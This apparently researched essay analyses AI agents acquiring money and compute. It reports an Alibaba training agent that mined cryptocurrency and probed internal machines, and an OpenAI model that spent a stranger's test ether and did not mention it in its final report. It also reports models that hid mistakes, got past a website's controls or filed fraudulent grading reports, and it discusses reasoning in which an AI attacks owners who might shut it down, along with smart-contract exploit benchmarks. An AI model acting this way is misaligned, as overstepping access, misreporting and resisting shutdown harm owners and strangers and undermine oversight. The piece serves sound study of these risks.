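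Seizing the assets may also be difficult. A court can order a bank to freeze an account, and the issuer of a stablecoin such as USDC can block an address, but nobody can take bitcoin from a wallet without the keys. A bond avoids this problem because a third party holds the money from the start. But the agent has to agree to post the bond, and an agent that already commits fraud has no reason to do so unless sellers or marketplaces refuse to deal with agents without one.

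Qu and colleagues warn that full personhood could shield developers from liability. A developer could put $1,000 in a risky agent's wallet, collect the profits while things went well, and tell anyone with a $1 million claim to sue the agent. They would therefore keep people partly liable if they materially help to deploy an agent or benefit from it, especially if they left out required safeguards. With that condition the proposal looks fairly modest, since claimants could sue the agent in addition to anyone they can already sue.

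### Property as a reason to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein would go further and give some AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Their argument is based on human safety and does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. It concerns future systems with roughly human abilities and goals that partly differ from ours, which might win a conflict with humans but could not be sure of it. It does not apply to Truth Terminal or other AIs that people can easily switch off.

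Salib and Goldstein argue that, under today's law, an AI with its own goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma with its owner. The owner loses money whenever the AI pursues those goals, so the owner has reason to shut it down or retrain it. Either would prevent the AI from reaching its goals, so the AI has reason to disable the humans first. They illustrate this with invented payoffs.

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
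|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans hold back | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the humans hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for the humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

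Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down has nothing left to lose. A promise never to shut it down is not credible, because people could break it later, and keeping it would help the AI but harm them. A contract not to attack would not help either, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

In a small contract, by contrast, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Without courts, each side would be tempted to take what the other delivered and give nothing back. In Salib and Goldstein's model, a side that does this gets a payoff of 5, compared with 3 for an honest exchange. If the victim can sue, the payoff from cheating falls to 2, so both sides prefer to keep their word. Each deal leaves them a little better off, and over many years the gains could exceed anything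 that either could seize now. The AI would also need property rights, so that its owner couldn't confiscate the computing time, but it would not need the right to vote.

An AI with savings and a business would also have something to lose, so a fine could deter it as fines deter companies. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an AI trades only as long as trade gains it more than force would. Salib and Goldstein in effect propose using the law to keep trade the better option.

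The payoff table suggests a limit to this. Suppose trade raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. An AI that expects the humans to hold back now does better by holding back too. But if it expects an attack, it still does better by attacking, which yields 1,000, than by holding back, which yields nothing. Peace and war are now both stable, so the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. Salib and Goldstein partly address this by arguing that a known legal rule can coordinate expectations even when nobody can strictly enforce it. That is plausible if the rule has been in place for years, but much less so if a government adopts it during a crisis.

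The argument also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AIs at some tasks for a while, and to keep a comparative advantage in others after that. But as in the hamburger and cat video example, an AI might still gain more by taking than by trading, and the gap could widen as AIs improve. Owning property might widen it further, because an AI that trades well can buy more compute and become harder to stop. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the worry that AIs will use their rights to gain power, but think this is less likely than it seems to make them more dangerous.

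AXRP's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses the unsettled questions of which AIs should get rights and whether companies could profitably build AIs that have them. A developer that spends billions of dollars on a model normally expects to keep what the model earns, so it might avoid building AIs that qualify for rights. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible to treat millions of copies of an AI with identical goals as a single actor, but a bank would still have to know which copies could withdraw money from the account, and a court would have to decide whether all of them should pay for one copy's fraud.

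### Laws that rule it out

Some American states have rejected AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids state and local government bodies from granting or recognizing it. Neither law makes an exception for a limited form of personhood, so on a plain reading they would also prevent an agent from becoming a defendant with its own assets.

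Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, deals with money more directly. It would bar AI systems from owning property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and would assign anything they produce to the people or organizations responsible for them. It would also bar them from serving as company directors or managers, so an AI could not formally run a shell company. The bill will expire if it does not pass by the end of the legislative session in December 2026.

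The main argument for such laws is that if an AI can never be a person, a developer can never claim that the AI alone is to blame. There is some political interest in the opposite approach. In *The Personhood Predicament*, a law firm's podcast on how jurisdictions treat the question, Forrest and Caravello cite Idaho's measure and a *Financial Times* article by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, titled "Argentina invites AI to free itself".

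Supporters of AI property rights would answer that a ban on AI ownership does not change an agent's incentives. It establishes who owns the money in a wallet but does not give anyone the wallet's keys, and an agent that cannot keep honest earnings has less reason to prefer them to stolen money. This matters little for present-day agents, which people can usually switch off. A ban would also have had little effect on Truth Terminal's fortune, since the tokens belong to a foundation.

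## The Alibaba training run that mined cryptocurrency

While working on a coding agent called ROME, a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent had used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to. The team described the incident in a technical report from December 31, 2025. Unlike Truth Terminal, which received its tokens from people, this agent may have been acquiring resources for itself, as instrumental convergence predicts, but the team disclosed too little to show why it mined the cryptocurrency.

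Mining means doing the repetitive calculations that keep some blockchains running, in return for new coins. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train AI, can also do these calculations.

### What the team reported

The report, *Let It Flow* (2025), is mainly about how to train agents and covers the mining in only a few paragraphs. ROME is fairly small. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), it has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses about 3 billion of them at a time. It reads a request, writes and runs code, looks at the result and tries again.

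ROME's training included reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that scores well on a task. The team chose about 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty from roughly 60,000 candidates. Each came with instructions, a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and automated tests that ROME could not see while it worked. ROME got a positive reward only if its work passed every test, so earning money would not have improved its score.

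Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like mining, and some like attempts to reach other machines inside the company. The team first suspected a faulty setting or a break-in, but the alerts recurred at irregular times over several runs. The team compared the alerts with its own records and found that the odd traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

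The team states that the agent diverted GPUs to mining, which slowed training, raised costs and created legal risks. The prompts had not mentioned mining, and the tasks did not require it. The team's statement is stronger evidence than an alert alone. Alibaba Cloud warns customers when a server contacts a mining pool, a group of miners who share the work and the coins, and a server can do that without earning anything.

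The team went through its logs and sorted the problems into three groups: unsafe actions, disregard for limits people had set, and conduct that people could not trust or check. It built new training tasks with hidden temptations. One coding task, for example, nudges the agent toward changing protected system files because that would be quicker. For later training, the team paired these tasks with example solutions that avoided the temptation. It also tightened ROME's restrictions, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*.

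The team did not disclose how long the mining ran, how many GPUs it used, which coin it produced, whether it earned anything or who would have received the money. It is also uncertain whether ROME was the miner. The account appears in the part of the report about preparing training data, and the team had used other models, including Claude and a larger Qwen model from Alibaba, to produce training examples for ROME. A commenter in the forum thread *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* therefore suspected one of those models. However, the team matched the alerts to records of reinforcement learning and blamed that stage of training, which suggests the miner was ROME or an earlier version of it.

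Few people noticed the passage until March 2026, when Alexander Long, who runs the AI company Pluralis, posted it on X. News reports followed, including Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The Block asked Alibaba, the research teams and the lead author, Weixun Wang, for comment but received no immediate reply.

### Mining as a means to an end

The Block inferred that the agent had apparently decided that more compute and money would help it complete its tasks. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to the "convergent instrumental goals" that safety researchers had predicted. The team never describes such a decision, and calls the mining one of several "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use". That phrase is hard to interpret because an instrumental action serves a purpose and a side effect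 ordinarily doesn't.

The circumstances do not fit this explanation well. The team says the practice stage of agent training can last hundreds of seconds, which leaves hardly any time to earn coins, spend them and benefit from the purchase before the tests run. It is also unclear what an agent fixing a software bug in a sandbox would have bought. The agent may still have misjudged its situation and pursued money it could never use.

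The best evidence of an instrumental goal would be the reasoning the agent wrote just before it started mining. The case would be strong if the agent had written that it needed coins to pay for a particular service and had then tried to pay. The attempt to pay would be more convincing than the reasoning alone, since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The team has published neither the reasoning nor any record of where the coins went.

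A commenter in the thread quotes a post on X, which may be Alibaba's follow-up, that suggests a different purpose. According to the post, a model doing a security audit had to investigate unusual processor use on a server. It deviated from its instructions and decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner in order to "construct a suspicious process scenario". If this is accurate, the agent used the miner as a means to its assigned task but was not trying to acquire anything.

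There is some reason to believe this. Alibaba Cloud tells customers that processor use above 80% can be a sign of mining, so a miner is an obvious idea during such an audit. One strange task among 2,000 could also come up repeatedly during training and set off alerts at irregular times. But the post doesn't explain why the agent tried to reach other machines. It also fits poorly with the original report, in which the agent used real GPUs for mining and ran up real costs. The audit prompt and the miner's code, neither of which is public, would probably settle the question, because a pretend miner doesn't need a working address to receive coins.

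### Habits from training

The agent might have mined without any purpose, by imitating examples in its training data. Live Science notes that nobody knows what prompted the mining and suggests that ROME's training data may have covered the subject. This is very plausible, because the team drew on about a million software repositories from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and on terminal sessions from developer forums, including some about running servers. Such material probably includes mining programs and complaints about servers hijacked for mining. A model with access to a command line and powerful GPUs might issue commands like those in some of these texts.

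To check this, researchers could search the training data for mining commands and compare them with the agent's. They could also give the same tasks to the model from before reinforcement learning. If it mined about as often, reinforcement learning would not be the cause. Outsiders can do a little of this now, because the Qwen3 base model and ROME are both available. But they don't have the tasks that led to mining, and the released ROME may behave better than the version that set off the alerts.

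Reinforcement learning could also have contributed through trial and error. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* reports the view that this training encouraged ROME to explore sequences of actions. A model must explore because it cannot learn from a successful method it never tries, but some of what it tries will be useless or harmful.

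A useless action can even get credit for a success. The team's method divides each episode into chunks that end when the agent uses a tool, and it gives more credit to chunks near the end. Suppose the credit shrinks by 5% with each chunk further back. If the agent starts a miner ten chunks before it successfully completes a task, that step receives about 60% of the full credit (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6).

But this accidental credit is unlikely to make mining a regular behavior. Successful episodes without mining strengthen other behavior and make mining less likely, so the effects should roughly cancel out over many episodes. Mining would become steadily more common only if episodes with mining passed the tests more often. Live Science describes mining as a way of getting a high score, but that is hard to believe given the scoring rule, unless one of the tests was badly flawed.

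If episodes with mining scored higher than those without, and the agent mined more often as training went on, training was probably rewarding mining by mistake. The team has not published the scores or a count of mining over time. It did say that the alerts followed no clear pattern over time, which is slight evidence against mining having become more frequent. Occasional exploration that drew on old training data would fit the irregular alerts better, and would not require the agent to want money.

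### Interference from outside

The mining software may have belonged to a human attacker. A commenter replying to sfv in *sfv's Shortform* argued that the agent could have installed a malicious software package without knowing what it contained. The agent had also opened a connection that could have let someone at a computer outside Alibaba control the server. The commenter pointed out that such a connection is almost useless to an agent already working on the server but very useful to an intruder looking for places to mine.

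Trend Micro, a security company, had studied earlier campaigns in which criminals tried to mine cryptocurrency on Alibaba's cloud servers. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described attackers who put miners on servers running LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models. *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports a warning from China's cybersecurity agency that malicious "skills", which are add-ons for AI systems, can trick users into running mining software.

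The team considered a break-in but dropped the idea because the traffic coincided with the agent's activity. That timing rules out an intruder who worked independently of the agent, but not a poisoned package, which would start mining when the agent installed or ran it. If only some tasks needed the package, the alerts would also come at irregular times. The team's statement that the agent started the steps that "led to" the traffic is true whether the agent set up the mining itself or the package did.

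The exact commands, a list of installed packages and the address that was to receive the coins should help show who wrote the miner. If the address matched one from a known criminal campaign, that would largely clear the agent. If the agent had generated the address or made it up, that would implicate the agent. None of this evidence is public. On the available facts, a poisoned package best explains the outside connection, but the team has seen the logs and its critics have not. One participant in the thread could not imagine competent researchers overlooking an employee's code or an outsider's instructions to the agent, though another easily could.

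Skeptics have raised doubts about the text of the report as well. An employee of Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, ran the report through that software. It classified most of the report as human-written, but the passage about the mining as AI-written. A model may therefore have chosen the word "instrumental", so the word is weak evidence of what the team thought. The result doesn't show that the story is false, since researchers often use a model to improve their English.

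A prediction market on the case will also be a weak check on the team's account. Under the terms quoted in the thread, one market pays out in favor of that account if no significant evidence against it has appeared by the closing date. The price could therefore be high just because traders expect Alibaba to release nothing more.

### What taken compute is worth

Whoever started the miner would have had little reason to rent GPUs for it. If mining earned more than the rent, GPU owners would mine for themselves instead of renting their hardware out. Other people would also start mining, and each miner would get fewer coins because a blockchain usually issues them at a roughly fixed rate. Mining on rented hardware may occasionally be profitable when a coin's price jumps, but it usually isn't.

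Suppose, using invented numbers, that a GPU rents for $2 an hour and can mine 10 cents' worth of coins in that time. Someone who rents it to mine loses $1.90 an hour, but someone who uses it without permission gains 10 cents while the owner loses $2 worth of computing. With a hundred such GPUs, the thief would make $240 a day and the owner would lose $4,800 worth of computing. Mining can therefore attract thieves even when it earns much less than the hardware's rental price, because they pay nothing for the compute and risk only getting caught.

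ROME's case is unusual because the hardware belonged to the organization running the agent. TechRound, citing *Forbes*, reports that laws against cryptojacking (mining on other people's computers) fit the case badly because Alibaba cannot commit that offense against itself. If the agent was responsible, the mining was still unauthorized.

The same numbers make it doubtful that the agent wanted compute. An agent that did would do better to run its own work on the GPUs, because an hour of mining on one GPU earns 10 cents, which would rent the same GPU for only three minutes. Mining makes sense only for an agent that needs money for something its hardware can't provide, such as a paid database or a person's help.

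Criminals have also found a more lucrative use for stolen compute. In 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group and its security company Mandiant investigated what they call LLMjacking, in which thieves use a company's account to run AI models at its expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that some victims' bills exceeded $100,000 in a day and that the largest reached about $1 million. In some cases, the intruders turned on AI services that the company had disabled.

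There is a regular market for stolen access, in which some groups break in and others collect the access and resell it. A service called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers think it can profit at that price only by using stolen keys, the codes that identify a paying customer. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

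The sellers probably receive only a small part of what their victims lose. Jet Night would have to sell almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to take in $1 million. Even so, Google's researchers expect criminals to prefer resale to mining because it brings in money quickly.

Because this market exists, an agent can sell access to AI models as well as buy it. It could also use a stolen key to run itself rather than resell the key. In the earlier freelance example, an agent that spent $5 on each attempt lost $2.50 on average. If the $5 all went on running the model and somebody else paid it, the agent would gain $2.50 per attempt without getting any better at the work. Stolen access could therefore keep an agent running even if its honest income didn't cover its expenses.

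But people carried out the thefts and sales in Google's findings, so the findings are evidence about the incentive, not about whether agents act on it. Selling access also requires finding customers, collecting their payments and replacing keys that stop working. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed the charges and canceled their keys. An agent that depended on one stolen key would stop when the owner canceled the key. An owner charged $100,000 a day would probably do that soon, but a large company might take months to notice an agent that used only a dollar's worth of compute an hour.

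## Money taken from others: a wallet at OpenAI and tests on smart contracts

On June 26, 2026, an OpenAI model that had no funds for a coding task spent tokens from somebody else's crypto wallet, although nobody had suggested it. The tokens had no market value. OpenAI released some of the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, so the public record is much fuller than Alibaba's account of ROME.

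### The Sepolia wallet

The model belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family and was still in training. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* quotes the model's assignment, which was to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and replace placeholder addresses with working smart contracts on Sepolia. Sepolia is a public test version of the Ethereum blockchain, where developers try out programs before releasing them on the main network. Publishing a contract there requires a fee in the network's test ether. According to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, the model could publish contracts if it found no suitable existing ones, but OpenAI had not given it a wallet containing test ether.

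The model first tried to get test ether by the permitted route, from websites called faucets that give it away, but its attempts failed, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*. It then checked the balances of 362 accounts whose secret keys were effectively public and found one with enough to pay the fee.

Its written reasoning shows some hesitation. It noted that anyone could steal the funds at any time and questioned whether using them would be ethical. It then decided that they were "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia's tokens were "valueless", and published the contract. The network fee came from the account, and no ether moved to another wallet.

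In its final report, the model wrote that it had completed the task but did not mention whose account the money came from. OpenAI found out on September 25, after expanding its monitoring that month, according to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*. OpenAI published a report in mid-October but withheld the amount and the wallet's address. Nobody has identified the owner.

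In response to this and other incidents, OpenAI said it had blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all such traffic (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Without internet access, a model in training cannot reach a stranger's account, but it may be just as willing to use one. The block also would not work for an agent that customers rely on to browse and buy things.

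### A need that came from the task

None of the model's goals mentioned ether, but it needed some because the contracts would not go live without it. The usual conditions for acquiring a resource were met, since paying the fee would complete the task, the account was easy to use and there was still time. The only doubt was whether a rule the model cared about forbade it, and the model raised that question and decided it in its own favor. OpenAI said a model can "substitute its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission", as quoted in The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

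The model tried the faucets first, but they were the obvious place to get test ether, so an agent with no scruples would probably have started there too. Its question about ethics is better evidence that permission affected its decisions, though the effect was evidently small.

The model took only what it needed. That fits an instrumental goal, since an agent that valued tokens for their own sake, like the one that hoarded keys, would have had reason to take more. But Protos describes the account as holding just enough for the job, so there may have been little else to take. A reserve of test ether would also have been useless once the task ended. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent with a longer task would build up savings.

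OpenAI asked for smart contracts on a network that charges a fee, so getting test ether from a faucet was arguably part of the job, but spending a stranger's balance was not. Some press accounts say the model was not allowed to do this, but Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* quotes the report as saying that OpenAI "gave no permission" to spend from an account the model found independently. On that wording, the model filled a gap in its instructions without defying an explicit order, though a careful contractor would have stopped and asked for the fee.

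The model's training may help explain why it didn't stop. Suppose a grader gives full marks for working contracts and none for a report that the agent ran out of funds. Taking the fee then scores better than reporting the shortage unless the grader checks where the money came from, and mentioning the source can only lower the score. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, made a similar point about OpenAI's agents after the break-in at Hugging Face. He wrote that when the scoring program misses cheating, it rewards the agent anyway, which makes similar cheating more likely. It is unclear whether the Sepolia run earned a reward.

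Engadget says the model hid what it did, which may be too strong. Tom's Hardware suggests that the model had already justified the spending to itself and saw no need to explain it. OpenAI has disclosed clearer cases of concealment. The Paypers describes one in which GPT-5.6 Sol put instructions in its task summaries to hide mistakes from users.

A different OpenAI model did much the same thing with data when a government website refused its request for hospital bed figures. The model got past the site's controls and downloaded 24 years of records, after questioning several times whether this was ethical. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, so training may have rewarded part of the behavior. Better grading would help, but OpenAI also uses models as graders, and on October 6 one of them tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation.

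### Whether worthless tokens count

Spending play money may be little evidence of how a model would treat real money. The model gave the tokens' lack of value as a reason, so it might well have refused to use real ether. Tom's Hardware adds that the model knew it was on a test network and probably did not realize it was doing anything wrong.

That reply treats a test network as if it were a test. Sepolia is open to the public, and the account could have belonged to a developer with their own work to finish. The tokens had no price, but they were useful, as the model had just found when it tried and failed to get some. Calling them valueless was convenient for the model at that point. Its other reasons, that the key was public and the funds looked abandoned, would apply equally to real ether.

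The Free Press Journal points out that on Ethereum's main network the same act would have taken real ether from somebody, but that doesn't establish whether the model would have done it. The situation would also be rarer there, because other people would probably have already emptied any account that held real money and whose key was public.

In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user of the company's coding agent, Codex, reports that it ran up $453 in charges in one day. According to the post, the session used up its subscription quota and then wrote a program to continue through a pay-per-use service. Its working folder contained keys for paid AI services, which the user's own application needed. The user was used to a different agent that always stopped to ask before spending money, and accepts some blame for expecting the same of Codex.

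This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, the agent bought compute without being asked so that it could continue its work. This is much milder than robbing a stranger, because the money was the user's and the agent had some excuse for thinking it could use a key it found in its own working folder. Neither incident involved taking a stranger's real money.

Researchers could test which of the Sepolia model's reasons mattered by repeating the task with four kinds of account, varying whether the tokens were worthless or apparently valuable and whether the account looked abandoned or in regular use. If the model spent only worthless tokens, the objection would be largely right. If it spent valuable tokens whenever the account looked abandoned, the risk would extend to any money that people leave poorly guarded. All four accounts would have to look real, since a model that detected a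 fake one might treat all the money as fake.

### How much a model could take

The Sepolia model needed hardly any skill, because the key was public. Taking money from a well-guarded account is harder, and researchers have measured how well models do it by having them attack smart contracts on a private copy of the blockchain. Smart contracts suit these tests because a mistake in the code can let someone withdraw funds that aren't theirs, and researchers can count the proceeds. As an example of the large sums at stake, Anthropic cites Balancer, a trading application from which an attacker took more than $120 million in November 2025.

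OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released a test called EVMbench in February 2026. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the test uses 120 known flaws from 40 collections of contract code. In the first part, the agent audits the code and reports any flaws. In the second, it must repair flaws without breaking anything else. In the third, it attacks contracts on a local blockchain with no internet connection, and the grader checks whether the balances have changed.

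OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 72.2% of the attack tasks, against 31.9% for GPT-5, a model about six months older. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose*, also reports that the best model found only about 46% of the flaws when auditing. Repairs succeeded 39% of the time, but 94% of the time when the agent had a hint about where to look, so the hard part was finding the flaw. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and current models would probably score higher than 72% on the attack tasks.

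Harvey concludes that AI is better at attacking than at defending. This is partly because a thief may need only one flaw, while the contract's owner needs to find them all. If a contract has three flaws and an agent has an independent 46% chance of spotting each, it will find at least one 84% of the time but all three only 10% of the time. The owner can make up some of the difference by running the audit repeatedly before any money goes in.

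Anthropic and MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, published a study in December 2025 that scored attacks in dollars. Its test, SCONE-bench, contains 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. According to CryptoRank, each agent had an hour per contract to find the flaw, write a working attack and increase its own balance by a minimum amount. Ten models together succeeded on 207 of the contracts.

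Some of those attacks were years old, and the models' training data could have included accounts of them. The researchers therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited only after March 2025. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* reports that models including Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 reconstructed 19 of these attacks. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* describes a further experiment in which agents examined 2,849 new contracts and found two previously unknown flaws.

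| Contracts | Successful attacks | Simulated proceeds | Average per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 that people attacked in 2020–2025 | 207 | $550.1 million | $2.7 million |
| 34 that people attacked after March 2025 | 19 | $4.6 million | $242,000 |
| 2,849 new contracts | 2 | $3,694 | $1,847 |

The average falls so steeply largely because of how the researchers chose the contracts. Those in the first two rows were included because a thief had already found a flaw in them and thought the money worth taking. The new contracts are closer to what an agent would find if it went looking for something to steal. Most of them may have had no flaw that would yield money, so two successes in 2,849 attempts does not mean that the agents missed 99.9% of the profitable flaws.

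### From simulated proceeds to income

GPT-5's search of the new contracts cost about $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It brought in $3,694 in simulated proceeds, for a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw. The search therefore met the break-even condition for a self-funding agent by only about eight cents per contract.

Such a thin margin depends on luck. If GPT-5 had found only one flaw of average value, it would have lost about $1,600. If a search of this size turns up two flaws on average, each worth $1,847 and occurring independently, the chance of finding one or none, and so losing money, is about 41%.

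The calculation also counts every simulated dollar as money the agent could keep. The agent would have to keep at least 94% of that money to cover the cost of the search, and several things could prevent this.

One is competition, because a thief can empty a contract only once and anyone can rent the same models. If ten agents searched the same contracts and each was equally likely to empty them first, each would spend $3,476 and could expect to take about $369. Programs also watch Ethereum for profitable transactions, so someone may copy an attack at the last moment and take the money instead.

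A real owner might also fix the code, pause withdrawals or move the money somewhere safer before the agent could use the flaw. The simulation leaves this out because the contract stays as it was when the researchers copied it. If owners acted in time on one flaw in ten, expected proceeds would drop to about $3,325 and the search would lose money.

Even after an agent steals tokens, a stablecoin's issuer or an exchange can freeze them. Every transfer on a public blockchain is visible, so investigators can follow stolen coins from wallet to wallet and warn the companies that might accept them. An agent could avoid exchanges by paying a compute provider directly, but the provider may refuse coins from a well-known theft or close the account later. An agent with a server bill due this week also can't wait years for the attention to fade, as a human thief can. But a theft of a thousand dollars,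 roughly the amount held in the new contracts, might attract little attention.

The $4.6 million figure can still be correct as a measure of harm. The study's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, presents it as a lower bound on the economic harm that these abilities could enable. Victims lose their money whether or not the thief can spend it, so the harm can be large even when theft is a poor way for an agent to fund itself.

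If cheaper models had halved the cost of the search, the profit would have risen from $218 to about $1,956. But lower prices also help developers of new contracts. At the study's rates, an attacker had to spend about $1,740 on searching for each flaw found, while a developer could have had one contract checked for $1.22. Checks are less useful for old contracts whose code nobody can change, because they may reveal flaws that can't be fixed.

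### Ability and tendency

In both EVMbench and the Anthropic study, researchers told the agents to attack contracts, so the results show what models can do when told to. A model that scored 100% might never steal anything on its own initiative. The Sepolia incident instead shows a model choosing to spend funds that weren't its own, in circumstances where almost any programmer could have done the same.

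The expected number of thefts depends on how able agents are to exploit flaws, how likely they are to try, and how often they get the opportunity. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, and in one of every thousand the agent is short of money and comes across a flawed smart contract. If agents try to exploit the flaw 1% of the time, they would commit about three thefts with GPT-5's success rate on EVMbench and about seven with GPT-5.3-Codex's. All the inputs except the success rates are invented, but the example shows that greater ability can double the number of thefts even if agents are no more willing to steal, and that a small tendency to steal can matter when companies run agents at very large scale.

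A more capable agent will notice more chances to steal, but it will also find more honest ways to get what it needs. If the model on Sepolia had got test ether from a faucet, it would have had no reason to look for a stranger's account. A more capable model might also judge more accurately whether an account is really abandoned, but it could equally be better at finding excuses.

Ability is much easier to measure than tendency. A benchmark has a fixed number of tasks, so its success rate has a clear meaning, while incidents come to light one at a time. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, leaves tests designed to provoke misbehavior out of its list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which makes the list more useful as evidence of tendency. The list includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR relies mostly on what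 companies disclose and cannot rule out much more severe incidents that they kept quiet about or never noticed.

OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents by mid-October, but the company says its disclosures are not meant to show how often models misbehave. Most of the 19 happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, so earlier counts would have been far too low. A company that discloses nothing might look safer than one that searches its records and publishes what it finds.

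A useful rate would have to include the cases in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI could search its training records for runs in which a model lacked something it needed and had an unauthorized way to get it, then count how many models used it, how many asked for help and how many gave up. The company now monitors all its training and evaluation traffic, which should make this easier. But blocking the live internet means fewer models will come across a real stranger's account.
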